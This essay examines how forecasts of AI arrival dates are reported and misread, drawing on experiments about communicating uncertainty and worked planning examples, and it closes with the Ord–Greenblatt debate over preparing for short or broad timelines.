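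The difference comes from adding two skewed distributions. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 years, and the second is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 12 years after that. Each step has a median of 2 years. Five of the nine equally likely totals are 13 years or more, so the median time to reach the second milestone is 13 years. Subtracting the first milestone's median from the second's gives 11 years for the second step, but the median for that step is 2 years.

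A government might plan to pass emergency laws between the two milestones. If it allowed three years based on Lifland's medians, it would more likely than not run out of time. Forecasters can prevent this mistake by giving a separate distribution for the interval.

### What a headline drops

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that, without a substantial slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 and expert-level AI had a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Nine days later, the military news site Defense One published Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), whose headline continued, "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year".

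The headline isn't false, but "may arrive as soon as" fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% one. Superintelligence is also a harder milestone than either of those in the forecast. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent only if its lead over the best human is twice as large as the best human's lead over the median human. One simple model in the November post, by the researcher Tom Davidson, does give superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep improving its own software in a runaway loop. The distinction affects what a defense ministry needs to prepare for, because a superhuman AI researcher would at first change what happens inside a few companies, whereas a superintelligence could change the balance of military power.

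Specialists take similar shortcuts. Tadepalli, who disputes the forecast, quotes its range of 35% to 65% for expert-level AI and then shortens it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027". At the low end of that range, the forecasters thought even expert-level AI was nearly twice as likely not to arrive by then as to arrive.

A short headline can be more exact. The Chinese article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) named the right milestone in its headline, a "super AI researcher" that might come next year. The text kept the condition about a slowdown and warned that METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, which the forecast relied on, was a guess.

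Academic articles citing the survey of AI researchers likewise mostly gave its date for tasks, 2047, and left out its date for occupations, 2116. Journalists have also left out the later date. The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* reported 2047 alongside the earlier dates from *AI 2027*.

Adamczewski thinks publishing two dates invites selective quoting, because people pick the one that suits them and only one will spread anyway. Adamczewski would instead pool the answers to both questions, which gives a median of 2073. That would stop the selective quoting, but a reader who saw only 2073 couldn't tell that the question's wording had moved the answer by 69 years. Adamczewski admits that a purist might say the experts have no stable opinion to report.

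### Whether showing uncertainty helps

Forecasters sometimes leave out the uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them or won't understand it. Experiments in other fields suggest that readers mostly keep their trust but do sometimes misunderstand the uncertainty.

In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on trust with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure about a topic such as unemployment or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that the true value could be higher or lower. Those told about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The ranges were much narrower than the decades-wide ranges in AI forecasts, so reporting uncertainty could reduce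 trust more in those forecasts.

In 11 studies published in 2018, with 4,806 participants, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested how people respond to advice about future events. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain. This is a reason to avoid summarizing a wide forecast as "no idea when it will happen", even though Toby Ord thinks that is closer to the truth than a single year. A forecaster who says "a one in four chance by 2029" admits as much uncertainty without seeming uninformed.

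In experiments that Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, participants managed a road company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads untreated before a freeze cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above one in six. Participants who saw that chance along with the temperature forecast made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, both when salting was worthwhile and when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more and were more likely to keep acting on it when it became less accurate. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but combining it with probabilities produced the best results.

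The way a range is drawn can undo the benefit of giving one. In a study published in 2013, Sonia Savelli and Joslyn showed people a temperature forecast with a bracket marking an 80% interval for the day's high or low. Although a key explained the bracket, 36% of the people who saw it thought its ends were the daytime high and the nighttime low. They mistook an uncertain forecast for two certain ones. Someone told that AI will arrive "between 2030 and 2040" could likewise think the change begins in 2030 and is complete by 2040.

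Planning for the median year of a forecast repeats a mistake people have made with hurricane maps. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone that should contain the path of the storm's center about two thirds of the time, often with a line down the middle. In 2004, the line for Hurricane Charley ran towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore well to the south, inside the cone. Kenneth Broad and colleagues reported in 2007 that many people in Florida had paid attention to the line and not the cone.

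People can also mistake the widening cone of uncertainty on a hurricane map for a growing storm. In experiments published in 2017, Lace Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Sarah Creem-Regehr compared the cone with a map of many possible tracks. The tracks gave people a better idea of where the storm was likely to go. But people gave too much weight to a single track when it passed over the exact place they had been asked about.

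A detailed AI scenario describes one possible future among many. *AI 2027* made one such future vivid, and readers had few others to compare it with. The team wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident, and they offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that the submissions were less exciting than the group had hoped. The two endings also diverge only after AI has begun to automate research in 2027, so they gave readers no alternative date for that step.

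The most promising format for dates may be the quantile dot plot, which shows a distribution as a small number of dots, each representing an equally likely outcome. In a 2018 experiment, Michael Fernandes and colleagues paid people according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus. People who saw 50 dots showing possible arrival times earned on average 97% of what a perfect decision-maker could expect, five percentage points more than people who saw a single predicted time. They also made more consistent decisions. Cumulative curves worked nearly as well, and both formats did better than text descriptions of uncertainty.

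A 20-dot plot of the date example would have ten dots between 2027 and 2030, ten between 2038 and 2051, and none in the years between. A reader whose project ends at the start of 2040 could count the 11 dots before that date and conclude that the chance of finishing too late is 55%.

No comparable experiment with AI arrival dates seems to exist. Bus passengers and road managers also get quick feedback, which lets them learn what a probability means in practice, but nobody will get 50 chances to plan for the arrival of AGI. An experimenter could still give people a budget and a forecast, vary the forecast's format, simulate arrival many times, and compare what their plans earn.

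### Three plans and one median

The date example shows what is at stake in such a test. Suppose a government can afford only one of three plans:

- Plan S pays 10 if AI arrives before 2032.
- Plan M pays 12 if it arrives from 2032 to 2036.
- Plan L pays 20 if it arrives after 2036.

Each plan pays nothing if AI arrives at any other time. The forecast gives these periods probabilities of 50.0%, 1.2% and 48.9%, so the expected values are

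S: 50.0% × 10 = 5.0

M: 1.2% × 12 = 0.1

L: 48.9% × 20 = 9.8.

The median is early 2032. An official who has heard only that date would choose M, by far the worst plan. If the official takes "2032" to mean any time within a year of the median, with all dates equally likely, M will seem to be worth about 7, or 50 times its real value.

Other one-number summaries lead to other plans. A planner who uses the highest peak, 2029, would choose S, and one who uses the mean, 2037, would choose L. L is the best plan here, but the mean leads to it only by luck. If L's payoff were 8 instead of 20, its expected value would be 3.9 and S would be the best plan, although the mean would still be 2037.

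Following the median also makes plans unstable. If ten percentage points of probability shift from one regime to the other, an official who follows the median will change plans twice.

| Weight on the early regime | Median | Plan for the median year | Value of S | Value of M | Value of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Second half of 2039 | L | 4.5 | 0.2 | 10.7 |
| 50% | Early 2032 | M | 5.0 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
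| 55% | Early 2030 | S | 5.5 | 0.1 | 8.8 |

Plan L is the best in every row, and would remain so until the early regime had about 66% of the weight.

The harm from planning around the median depends on how each plan's value varies with the date AI arrives. Plan M fails so badly because it yields value only if AI arrives during a gap in the distribution, as a program tied to a particular government or generation of chips might. Suppose M is instead a safety institute that opens in 2032 and stays useful until AI arrives. It then also yields 12 if AI arrives after the gap, which raises its expected value to 6.0, so choosing it would still be a mistake, but a much smaller one.

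If all three plans stay useful when AI comes later than they were designed for, their order changes again, even though the forecast is the same. S is ready first, so it yields 10 whenever AI arrives. Its expected value is therefore 10.0, slightly more than L's 9.8.

The government could also divide its money. If payoffs are proportional to spending, an equal split between S and L is worth 7.4, which is less than L alone, but it cuts the chance of getting nothing from 51% to 1%. Usually, however, the first part of a budget does more good than the last. If payoffs grow with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the money buys half of a plan's payoff, the best division is about a fifth on S, four fifths on L and practically nothing on M. This division is worth 11.0, more than any single plan. Under these assumptions, a government whose forecast has two peaks does better to fund a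 plan for each peak than a compromise between them.

Mowshowitz applies a similar test to plans made after the November 2026 forecasts. A plan is bad if it needs AI to arrive later than 2027, or if it needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a possibility.

### Sprint or marathon

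In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord draws practical advice from the case for wide distributions. He warns that officials who hear that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive may simply pick the date they like, much as a mayor might ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because it will probably stay quiet. They may also wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until there is little time left to act. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it.

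Ord is less sure that people who work on AI risk need to hear this. They hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. If transformative AI comes in 2035, different companies may be leading, China may have a strong chip industry, and the public may be angry about unemployment. Plans that depend on the people now in power would then be less useful, and slow projects such as founding a research field or training students would have had time to produce results.

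Ord's main example is writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time, even after allowing for AI.

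Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Ord that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He gave fully automated AI research a 50% chance of arriving within five years and a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half. He thought each hour of work aimed at early arrival does more good because fewer people are doing it, the world it has to fit is closer to today's, the danger is greater, and people think more practically about the near future. He also expected such work to carry over well if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival would be less useful if AI comes early.

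The two positions are easier to compare in a formula. Suppose someone can either write the book or do a project that pays off at once. The book is worth B if AI takes more than five years and nothing if it doesn't. The immediate project is worth k if AI comes within five years and t if it comes later, so k stands for leverage and t for how well the work carries over. Set k to 1 for no extra leverage and t to 1 for work that carries over fully. The book is the better choice if

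B > (odds of arrival within five years) × k + t.

Ord's odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and Greenblatt's are 1 to 1. The table shows how large B has to be, with a made-up figure of 3 for high leverage.

| Immediate project | Ord's odds | Greenblatt's odds |
|---|---|---|
| No extra leverage, doesn't carry over | 0.25 | 1 |
| No extra leverage, carries over fully | 1.25 | 2 |
| High leverage, doesn't carry over | 0.75 | 3 |
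| High leverage, carries over fully | 1.75 | 4 |

Ord remarks that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. If so, many books would clear the bar of 2 that Greenblatt's odds set without extra leverage, but the bar of 4 would rule out far more of them. The formula multiplies probabilities by leverage, so Ord and Greenblatt differ more when both are counted than on probabilities alone. Carrying over adds at most 1 whatever the odds, so it is the biggest question for someone with Ord's odds and a smaller one for someone with Greenblatt's.

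Greenblatt's and Ord's odds differ partly because they define the milestone differently. Greenblatt was forecasting automated AI research, which would probably come before Ord's milestone of AI that could take over the world. Ord agrees that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Greenblatt's claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage holds only up to a point. Suppose a piece of work raises the odds of a good outcome by a tenth. If the chance of a good outcome is 50%, the work adds 2.4 percentage points, but if the chance is 95% or 5%, it adds only about half a point. Short timelines therefore increase leverage if they turn a fairly safe world into one with even odds, but reduce it if they make disaster nearly certain. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go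 well if somebody builds it in 2027, and would rather gain time.

The counterargument Greenblatt found most persuasive was that a large share of effort should perhaps go into making a good future better, not just into preventing disaster, and that this work may have more leverage if AI comes late. He didn't accept either claim at the time, but said he was very uncertain.

Nobody has measured how well work carries over, but it must vary a lot. A method for detecting deception in AI might keep working for several generations of models, while a good relationship with one minister's office may not survive the next election. People can judge this for their own projects more easily than they can forecast AGI.

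A misread date affects the decision by changing the estimated odds. In January 2026, someone planning a book who took newspaper reports to mean that AI would upend everything in 2034 might have put the odds of arrival within five years near zero. The book would then have needed a value of at most 1, regardless of the alternative's leverage. Kokotajlo's median for AGI that month was December 2030, which makes the odds about even and raises the value needed to as much as 4.
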